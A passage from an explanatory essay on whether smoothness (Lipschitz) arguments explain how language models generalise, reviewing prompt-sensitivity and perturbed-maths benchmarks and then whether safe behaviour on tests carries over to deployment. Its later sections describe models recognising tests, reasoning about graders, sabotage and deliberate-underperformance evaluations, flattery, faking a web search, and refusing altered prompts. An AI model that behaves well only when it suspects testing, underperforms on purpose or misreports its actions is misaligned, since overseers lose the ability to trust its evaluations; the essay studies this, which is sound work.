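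Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the options, without letting it write an answer. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On maths problems, where the automatic scoring recognises equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little under either automatic scoring or a model judge.

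*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports this explanation with 140,000 answers from four models on seven tasks. Differences in accuracy between formats depended strongly on whether the scoring software could extract an answer from the output. These differences can still matter in practice. If a payroll program has to read the model's answer, an unreadable answer is a failure, so a test for that use should examine the output the program receives.

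A model's accuracy can also stay the same across templates while its answers change. If it gets the first half of the questions right with one template and the second half right with another, it scores 50% both times, but every question changes between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues had people check 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were all right or all wrong, and for the other 27% the result depended on the template. On ARC-Challenge, 7 of the 50 questions changed for Gemma-2, even though its average accuracy hardly varied. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 24 of the 50 changed, perhaps because Gemma-2 was often guessing.

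Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have little effect. That is fair for ranking models, but a Lipschitz bound is about individual prompts, and by that standard 27% is a lot. The figure does overstate how often two templates disagree, because a question counts as changed even if only one of the 12 templates gives a different answer from the rest.

Sadrieh measured this kind of variation in four models. On average, 54% of the variability in results on individual questions came from the interaction between the template and the question, which average accuracy per template does not capture. A single template was rarely the best or worst for every question.

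Training can reduce a model's sensitivity to phrasing. When Sadrieh trained on several phrasings at once, at least two of them pushed 57% of the parameters in opposite directions. Resolving these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variance per question in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. Another method, which penalises a model for giving different outputs to different phrasings, made outputs more consistent on the training distribution but not on the test distribution. So a model can be smooth on prompts from one source but not on prompts from another.

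### Random damage to prompts

In May 2026, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues reported in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* large losses in accuracy from changes that a human reader would ignore. They altered the layout of a prompt, or added typos, markup and invisible characters to its text. The table shows the average share of accuracy that each model lost.

| Model | Format changes | Text changes |
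|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 17.9% | 2.8% |

The typical loss is probably smaller, because the researchers kept only tasks on which the changes lowered performance by more than 1%. They also used base models, which developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions. But the problem also occurs outside multiple-choice scoring. When the Qwen model had to write out answers to the GSM8K word problems, text changes lowered its score by 34.3 points.

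Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the damage to a systematic shift. Random changes to an input often push a score mostly in one direction, rather than up as often as down. Subtracting an estimate of this shift recovered between 20% and 93% of the lost accuracy on average, depending on the model and the type of change. It also removed between 1% and 16% of the accuracy on clean prompts.

Their theory includes a bound on how far a score with Lipschitz constant γ can move when noise changes each of n coordinates by at most c. With m examples and an allowed failure probability of φ, the bound is

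C + cγ × √(2n ln(2m/φ))

where C is the largest average shift. They conclude that a small Lipschitz constant isn't enough for robustness if C is large. Under the usual straight-line distance, this is a mistake. The noise moves an input by at most c√n, so it moves the score by at most γc√n, and the average shift can't be larger than that either. The second term of their bound is always larger than this elementary limit, and about four times as large for the values m = 70 and φ = 0.05 that they use. A small enough constant would therefore guarantee robustness, but they don't establish one for these models.

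A second bound in the paper replaces the Lipschitz constant with the measured variance of the score, and this bound does depend on the average shift. Zhou and colleagues use such measurements to certify prompts. For a certified prompt, the model should answer at least 90% of randomly altered versions correctly. For format changes, they could certify 7.9% of prompts for Llama and 9.4% for Qwen, rising to 17.4% and 55.7% after the correction. These certificates are weaker than a Lipschitz guarantee because they cover random changes from a known distribution and allow a few bad cases, but they are based on measured quantities.

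### Distances inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for the cause of the sensitivity in the hidden representations. They start from an approximate bound for two prompts with the same meaning:

change in log-probability of the correct answer ≲ slope at the first prompt × distance between the hidden representations.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between two prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive because they move such prompts apart. The evidence for this is thin, because their formula gives only an upper bound on the change, and a large bound doesn't show that the change is large. The formula also uses the slope at only one of the two prompts, which is reliable only if the prompts are very close together, and a distance of 70 may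 be much too far.

The measurements are still useful for choosing a distance. On open-ended instructions, typos moved the hidden representations of Qwen1.5-4B furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. Edit distance would usually rank synonyms as the largest change, because a typo changes one character and a synonym changes several. A small Lipschitz constant under edit distance is therefore little evidence of a small constant under distance between hidden representations, or the reverse.

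Liu and Chu also found that templates explained more of the variation in the next token's score than questions did, in all but two small GPT-2 models. This may be less alarming than it sounds, because a template that raises all tokens' scores by the same amount doesn't change their probabilities.

*Entropy-informed Decoding*, also from May 2026, reports measurements to support its own Lipschitz assumption. The researchers added small random noise to the input embeddings of 100 prompts, 25 from each of four benchmarks. They measured how far the next-token probabilities shifted and how much the log-likelihood of a fixed continuation changed. The text of the prompts stayed the same, so the measurements do not test the effect of rewording. A line fitted to the results has a slope of 0.04, and 95% of the individual ratios were at most about 1.5.

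Each ratio compares the change in the continuation's likelihood with the change in the next-token probabilities. Both are measured from the model's outputs, and the ratio doesn't include the distance between the original and altered inputs. A model could therefore turn a tiny edit into a huge shift in next-token probabilities and still have a low ratio. The experiment also didn't check whether any answer was correct. The 95th percentile is nearly 40 times the fitted slope, so here too a single summary figure gives little information about the upper tail.

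The experiment doesn't fully test the paper's assumption either. The assumption is about the best continuations after two different choices of the next token, but the experiment uses one continuation throughout. *Entropy-informed Decoding* also claims that paraphrases shift next-token probabilities only modestly, but the plot it cites again shows the effect of noise in the embeddings rather than the effect of paraphrasing.

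The paper makes the related but false claim that entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, changes by at most a fixed multiple of the square of the shift in probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, moving a small amount δ from the first to the second raises the entropy by about 2.2δ, which exceeds any fixed multiple of δ² once δ is small enough.

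### Altered arithmetic and reasoning problems

Changing the numbers in a problem usually changes the correct answer, so it tests whether the model's output changes when it should. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. They reported that 25 models did worse on the variants, and took this as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

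Długosz and colleagues repeated the test on 20 of the open models, allowing for differences in difficulty between questions. They found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had said. Once they accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

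With only 100 underlying questions, though, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach significance, so the other 12 models may also be affected. All the models in the reanalysis have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent.

The follow-up tests are more informative than the count because they show different weaknesses, which a single Lipschitz constant wouldn't distinguish. When Długosz and colleagues asked Microsoft's phi-2 to write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, the drop disappeared, which suggests that the model could set the problems up but struggled with larger numbers. Google's gemma-2b improved when the worked examples listed the given quantities under a heading. Meta-Llama-3-8B did much worse with reworded examples and often gave no answer at all.

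Some studies start from problems that the model has already solved. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) describes a method that replaces the numbers in such problems and recomputes the answers. Starting from solved problems suits the central inequality, which requires a low known error, but it makes some decline in accuracy almost inevitable. Suppose a model solves 80% of a family of equally hard problems, and success on one version is independent of success on another. The model will then solve 80% of the variants of the problems it got right, so its accuracy appears to fall from 100% to 80% even though the variants are no harder.

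The same difficulty affects *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which counts cases where a model gets the original right and the variant wrong. The originals and variants in its 677 pairs differ only in people's names or in how they write numbers, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". Also counting cases where the model gets the original wrong and the variant right would show whether the variants are harder or the model is just inconsistent.

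Golsefid's test suite has 4,473 variants of the questions behind GSM-Symbolic. The correct answer is supposed to stay the same in the families of variants that the table covers. The first row gives ordinary accuracy on the original questions. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers on the variants, with more weight on those whose text changed more.

| Type of change | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
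|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typos and noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Formatting | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Padding | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

The two stronger models, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, handled everything well except conflicting instructions. These instructions changed less of the text than the average variant did, whereas padding that doubles the length of a problem puts it at a distance of at least 0.33 from the original. Text distance is therefore a poor guide to which changes cause errors in these models. Some of the errors may also be debatable, because it isn't obvious that the original answer is still correct when a prompt ends by telling the model to override the calculation.

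Golsefid also made some problems unanswerable, so that the correct response was to point this out. The models flagged missing essential information in 92% to 95% of cases. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-4o-mini flagged it in only 7% or 8% of cases. Otherwise they carried on with the arithmetic and returned a number. They went wrong because their output changed too little when the correct response changed from a number to an objection.

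*GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), which tests models on altered maths problems in Bangla, reports a similar contrast. The best models scored above 85% when the numbers were changed, but all models scored between 6.6% and 31.8% on the "critical thinking" variants. The paper attributes these low scores to weak multi-step reasoning. However, in GSM-Plus, an English benchmark with the same categories, these variants omit a fact needed for the answer, so the models may have scored poorly because they didn't notice it was missing. Golsefid's models did far better with missing information, so the language, the instructions or the scoring may also matter.

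Harsher changes to prompts reveal clearer differences between models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 automatic text transformations to problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Golsefid says these include ciphers and reversed text. Leading models were largely unaffected, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and all of it on some transformations. Reversing a long problem puts it many edits away from the original, so nearness in edit distance can't explain the leading models' success on reversed problems.

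The same benchmark has a test in which a model solves several unrelated problems in a row. Open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters became less accurate on the later problems. Each problem kept its original wording, but the text before it had grown, so the distance in the Lipschitz assumption has to cover the whole prompt.

### Success on distant inputs

Models also seem to succeed on some tasks that are even further from any known example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, game-like interactive environments whose rules and goal the player has to discover. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, leading models scored about 0.5% at best. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments.

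Nobody has measured how far these environments are from Astra's training data. The test environments aren't public, but the training data may have included similar games. If the distance is large, this score would be consistent with the Lipschitz argument, but the argument wouldn't explain it.

The foundation also reports a score of 99.9% with another harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The harness affects what text the model sees, so it is part of the input. Two tests of the same model in the same environment can therefore involve quite different prompts.

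### Inferring the task

Where nearness doesn't explain a model's success, the model may have inferred a hidden task from the prompt, as Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) propose in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their theory, every training document has an underlying concept that governs how its words follow one another, so a model that predicts text well has learned to infer the concept. A prompt made of separate demonstrations looks unlike any training document, but the demonstrations share a concept, and evidence for it accumulates across them, as in Tong and colleagues' theorem about instructions.

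Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text of this kind. The models could learn from demonstrations of familiar concepts but not of new ones. Models trained on text with random transitions between tokens also failed. Their training text contained every possible transition but lacked the structure that connected the tokens.

One can separate this explanation from smoothness by keeping the distance fixed and varying the evidence. In the prompt "2 # 2 = 4", "3 # 5 =", the symbol could mean addition or multiplication. Inserting "1 # 4 = 5" shows that it means addition, while inserting a second "2 # 2 = 4" leaves the meaning ambiguous. Both insertions are the same edit distance from the original prompt, but if the model infers the task, it should do better with the first. One could also replace "#" with a long made-up word throughout, which produces a large edit distance without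 changing the evidence.

A defender of the smoothness assumption could reply that the right distance measure would reflect the evidence, but they would then have to choose that measure before the test.

### Combining learned steps

A model may also solve a new problem by combining steps it has already learned, as in the chains that Liang and colleagues studied. If so, errors should depend on which steps a problem needs rather than on its distance from a known problem.

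A small experiment could test that by training one copy of a model on sums that involve carrying a digit and another on sums that don't, with both sets equally close in value to the test sums. If both copies have no training errors and the same Lipschitz constant, the central inequality gives the same bound for both. If only the first copy can solve new sums with carrying, the missing step matters more than the distance. The addition experiments of Tong and colleagues couldn't show this, because the model had practised only one of the two procedures.

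### Short prompts and ordinary sampling

A different kind of guarantee concerns the choice of a prompt. If someone tries many prompts on n examples with known answers and keeps the best one, its score may be partly luck. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Prompt Engineering May Not Require Rethinking Generalization*, limit how much luck could have raised the score. They use a PAC-Bayes bound, which compares a chosen model with a distribution fixed before seeing the data. Their distribution is a language model, which gives ordinary-looking prompts a higher probability than strange ones.

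For a single chosen prompt with probability P, a simple version of the bound is

expected error ≤ error on the n examples + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof gives each possible prompt a share δP of the total chance of failure and applies a standard sampling bound to each. Because the shares add up to at most δ, the result holds for every prompt at once, including the one that somebody picked after seeing the scores.

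For a prompt of ten tokens, each with a probability of 1/50, and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.046 with 10,000 examples and 0.46 with 100. Akinwande and colleagues studied image classifiers that take a text prompt, and their bounds were often within a few percentage points of the actual error on ImageNet.

This PAC-Bayes result assumes that the new inputs come from the same source as the n examples, and it doesn't use a distance or a Lipschitz constant. It can therefore explain why a well-chosen prompt keeps working on fresh inputs of the same kind, but not on inputs from a new source. To test whether it is the better explanation, one could compare prompts that have equal probability but lie at different distances from known prompts. The PAC-Bayes term is the same for all of them, so if the gap between their error on the n examples and on fresh ones grew with distance, another factor would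 have to explain the growth.

### Equal test loss, different behaviour

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* that test loss doesn't determine how a model behaves on unfamiliar prompts. Two models can assign the same probabilities to all text from the training source, and so have the same test loss, but give entirely different completions for a prompt that never occurs in that source.

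Their argument applies to smoothness too. Suppose one function always returns a + b, and another replaces any term above 99 with 99 before adding. The two functions agree whenever both terms are at most 99, and both have a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the value distance. But for 500 + 500, the first returns 1,000 and the second returns 198. So we can't tell from the test loss and the Lipschitz constant which function we have.

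Xie and colleagues found that larger models learned better from demonstrations than smaller ones with the same training loss. To investigate why, one could train many models to the same test loss, measure how sensitive each is to changes in its input, and test whether the less sensitive models are more accurate on prompts far from the training data. If they are, smoothness might be part of the explanation, although some other difference between the models could cause both the smoothness and the accuracy.

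A stronger test would vary the smoothness deliberately. Newhouse and colleagues' method can impose different limits on a model's Lipschitz constant during training, so one could compare models with equal test loss but different limits. For now, that is practical only on easy tasks. On web text, their most tightly limited model was much less accurate than the ordinary one, so matching their test losses would require making the ordinary model much worse.

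## Extending tested behaviour to deployment

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it misbehaves, for example by lying to users or deleting files without permission. If it behaves acceptably on every test prompt, they want to conclude that it will also do so after release. To apply the Lipschitz argument to this claim, let a prompt's misconduct score be the probability that the model does something unacceptable in response.

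The correct score is 0 for every prompt, but we still need a target that changes slowly, because the score depends on the target. If a prompt says "You may delete the backups", deleting them is acceptable, and if it says "You may not delete the backups", it isn't. A model that deletes them both times gives the same output, but its score jumps from 0 to 1. A guarantee therefore needs a Lipschitz constant for the score, not just for the model's output.

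### A smooth function that passes every test

Suppose that every deployment prompt is at least a distance δ from every test prompt. Write dist(x) for the distance from a prompt x to the nearest test prompt, and imagine a model with

score(x) = min(1, dist(x) / δ).

The model passes every test because dist(x) is 0 on test prompts, which makes the score 0. It misbehaves on every deployment prompt because dist(x) is at least δ there, which makes the score 1.

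Its score is nevertheless Lipschitz. For any prompts x and y, the triangle inequality gives

dist(x) ≤ distance(x, y) + dist(y)

because one way to get from x to a test prompt is to go through y. The same holds with x and y swapped, so dist changes by at most the distance between the two prompts. Dividing by δ multiplies this limit by 1/δ, and capping the result at 1 can't make it change faster. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1/δ. (With a text distance like Golsefid's, which violates the triangle inequality, it can be larger.)

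For δ = 0.2, the Lipschitz constant is at most 5. The score is 0.25 at a distance of 0.05 from the tests, 0.5 at 0.1, and 1 at 0.2 or more. A million extra tests wouldn't help if they were all at least 0.2 from the deployment prompts, because the same construction would give a function that passes those tests too.

Ruling out this function requires certifying a constant below 5 or placing tests closer to the deployment prompts. Even then, the guarantee may be weak. The table shows the highest score that a certified constant allows if the model scores 0 on every test.

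| Certified constant of the score | 0.02 from a test | 0.2 from a test | 0.5 from a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.025 |

A Lipschitz constant of 2 rules out the function above, but it still allows misconduct 40% of the time at a distance of 0.2 from a tested prompt, and every time at 0.5. With a constant of 5, limiting misconduct to 1% requires a tested prompt within 0.002 of every deployment prompt. Nobody has certified a useful constant for a large language model, and tests can rarely cover deployment prompts that closely.

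### Models that can tell tests from use

Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked them which was which. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Among the closed models, the newest in each family did best. The models may be responding partly to features unrelated to testing, since the identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

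In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

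These results don't measure δ, but a model's ability to recognise tests can give a lower bound on it. Suppose a model computes an estimate g, between 0 and 1, that a prompt is a test. If g is at least 0.9 on every test and at most 0.1 on every deployment prompt, and has a Lipschitz constant of 4, then tests and deployment prompts are at least 0.8/4 = 0.2 apart. Suppose also that the model's misconduct score is (0.9 − g)/0.8, cut off at 0 and 1. This score is 0 on every test and 1 on every deployment prompt, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 4/0.8 = 5. So if a smoothness limit allows a model to recognise tests this confidently, a slightly looser limit also allows it to behave completely differently in deployment.

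In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that a model had begun to mention alignment tests more often during training. These tests check whether a model acts as its developers intend, usually by giving it an opportunity to cheat or deceive. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) gives more detail on the experiment, which covered a part of the training of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. The share of alignment-test samples in which the model's written reasoning said that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

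After training, the model was not clearly better at telling real transcripts from tests when the researchers asked it to. Training therefore seems to have made it suggest more often that it might be in a test, without improving its ability to recognise one.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader category of reasoning, about how someone might grade or monitor the model. The results were mixed. In a test about falsifying records, such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between the end of this training stage and release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The improvement on the first test is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or may just have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

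In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated research work at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage it. When the models could reason first, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without reasoning, the figures were 12.7% and 26.5%. The researchers found no sabotage, but note that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody would catch it.

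*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the model Beam suggested that it was being tested about as often on real prompts as on safety tests, except on a test of attempts to talk it out of its rules. The report adds that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

A direct way to check whether a model behaves differently in deployment is to give it the same task in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, recommend this because an average over both settings can hide the difference. A model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, which is below the agreed limit of 10%. If the rate is 20 percentage points higher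 in use, it is 25%, which is above the limit. If the two versions of the prompt are 0.05 apart, a difference of 0.20 in the score means that its Lipschitz constant is at least 4.

### Whether good conduct carries over

Many AI safety proposals involve training a model where people can check its behaviour and relying on it to behave equally well where they can't. Some alignment researchers object that this out-of-distribution generalisation often goes unexplained. For example, developers might train one model to explain another's hidden representations. They can only train it on questions whose answers they can verify, but they most want the explanations they can't verify. The critics want researchers who make such proposals to avoid this step, show that it is smaller than in competing proposals, or test it thoroughly.

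If we rejected in advance every inference from tested behaviour to new inputs, we would also expect neural networks to fail at much of what they do well. This common argument is a good reason to test such an inference instead of assuming that it fails. But most of those successes are in capability, and good conduct arguably carries over to new situations less readily.

According to that argument, almost any training task rewards good reasoning, even if the task is badly designed, whereas conduct improves only if the training specifically rewards good conduct. Mistakes in capability also tend to become apparent. A model with a faulty rule for carrying digits may find that the accounts don't balance, and work out what went wrong. Nothing comparable exposes a model's learned habit of flattering users instead of being honest with them, and satisfied users may even reinforce it. Finally, a model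 can pass a conduct test by working out what the testers want to see, but it can hardly pass a difficult maths test without being good at maths.

This argument is plausible, though it rests on reasoning, not experiments. Some capability errors also go unnoticed, and people do complain about bad conduct. Still, the argument is a reason not to assume that whatever lets leading models solve maths problems with reversed text will also keep their conduct acceptable on prompts equally far from the tests.

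### Broadening the training situations

Another suggestion is to train models on a wider range of situations, so that fewer deployment inputs are far from anything seen in training. Developers could include the decisions they worry about most, such as whether to evade human control, instead of hoping that good behaviour in everyday chats will extend to them. They could also vary the setting, length and wording of each decision, so that the model is less likely to link good behaviour to one kind of prompt.

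In the separation example, adding new situations helps if they are close to the deployment prompts and the model behaves well in them. If the constant is 5 and every deployment prompt is within 0.02 of such a situation, the score would be at most 0.1. However, developers can add only a limited number of situations, and in a space with many dimensions they have to know which differences matter.

Invented situations may also look staged, and the model could then learn to behave well when a situation seems staged. That would not narrow the gap between staged and real situations. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose stated awareness of tests rose from 20% to 80% during training. Some critics attribute the rise to training on test-like situations, but the figures alone don't establish the cause.

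### How well tests cover ordinary requests

A defender of the claim about conduct can reply that the separation example assumes a gap that may not exist for ordinary requests. Developers can build tests from their records of millions of real conversations. Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They kept each conversation up to a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They then compared these rates with those after release.

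Across three releases and 20 kinds of misconduct, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a kind of misconduct became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the kinds of misconduct that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts. The simulated conversations also looked much less like tests, and their rates of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

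This is good evidence that tests can represent ordinary chats, but for GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall. The worst prediction was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and a smaller part to changes in what users asked.

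The support here is also statistical, because the tests come from nearly the same source as the deployment prompts. This doesn't show that each new conversation is close to a tested one. If a disastrous failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Old conversations also don't cover situations that arise only when a model gains new tools.

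Rare, high-stakes decisions are the hardest to cover with tests. On ordinary tasks in Souly and colleagues' simulated coding environment, the best Claude model they tested could tell the simulation from real use only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. On the sabotage tasks, the models could still tell the difference, often because the stakes were higher than in normal work. More realistic software can't fix this, and if models don't yet do such work in practice, there are no real examples to build tests from.

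### Smoothness inside the model

The defender can also reply that we are using the wrong distance. A test and a real request may differ in format and wording but be close in the model's hidden representations if both involve the same decision. If the misconduct score varies slowly with distance in those representations, good behaviour on the test would be evidence about how the model would behave on the real request.

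Some evidence suggests that models also represent the difference between testing and deployment. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) took 16 pairs of short prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and computed the average difference between their hidden vectors. In all six open models they studied, this direction helped separate real conversations from questions in an honesty test. At each model's best layer, a random real conversation scored as more deployment-like than a random test question over 70% of the time. The scores still overlap a lot, and some of the separation may come from differences in topic and style between the conversations and the test questions. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such internal signals grow stronger with model size,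 across 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Heidari and colleagues found almost no link between a prompt's position along this direction and whether the model mentioned a test, but pushing the hidden vectors towards the test side made the model mention tests more often. The researchers didn't measure whether misconduct varies smoothly with hidden distance, which the defender needs to know.

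To support the reply, researchers would have to choose a layer in advance and use it to measure how far a random sample of real requests lies from the nearest tested prompt. The most distant requests matter more than the average. Researchers would also need misconduct rates for pairs of prompts, including pairs that pose the same decision with and without signs of a test. Any pair whose rates differ sharply relative to the distance between the prompts would count against the claim. Even if they found no such pair, a guarantee would require an upper bound on the score's Lipschitz constant.

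Researchers could also shift a model's hidden vectors towards the test side or the deployment side and record how its behaviour changes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tried this with o3 and got different results from test to test. In some cases, shifting the vectors in either direction removed the misconduct. They take this to suggest that, at least for o3, the difference between evaluation and deployment isn't the right concept for explaining its behaviour.
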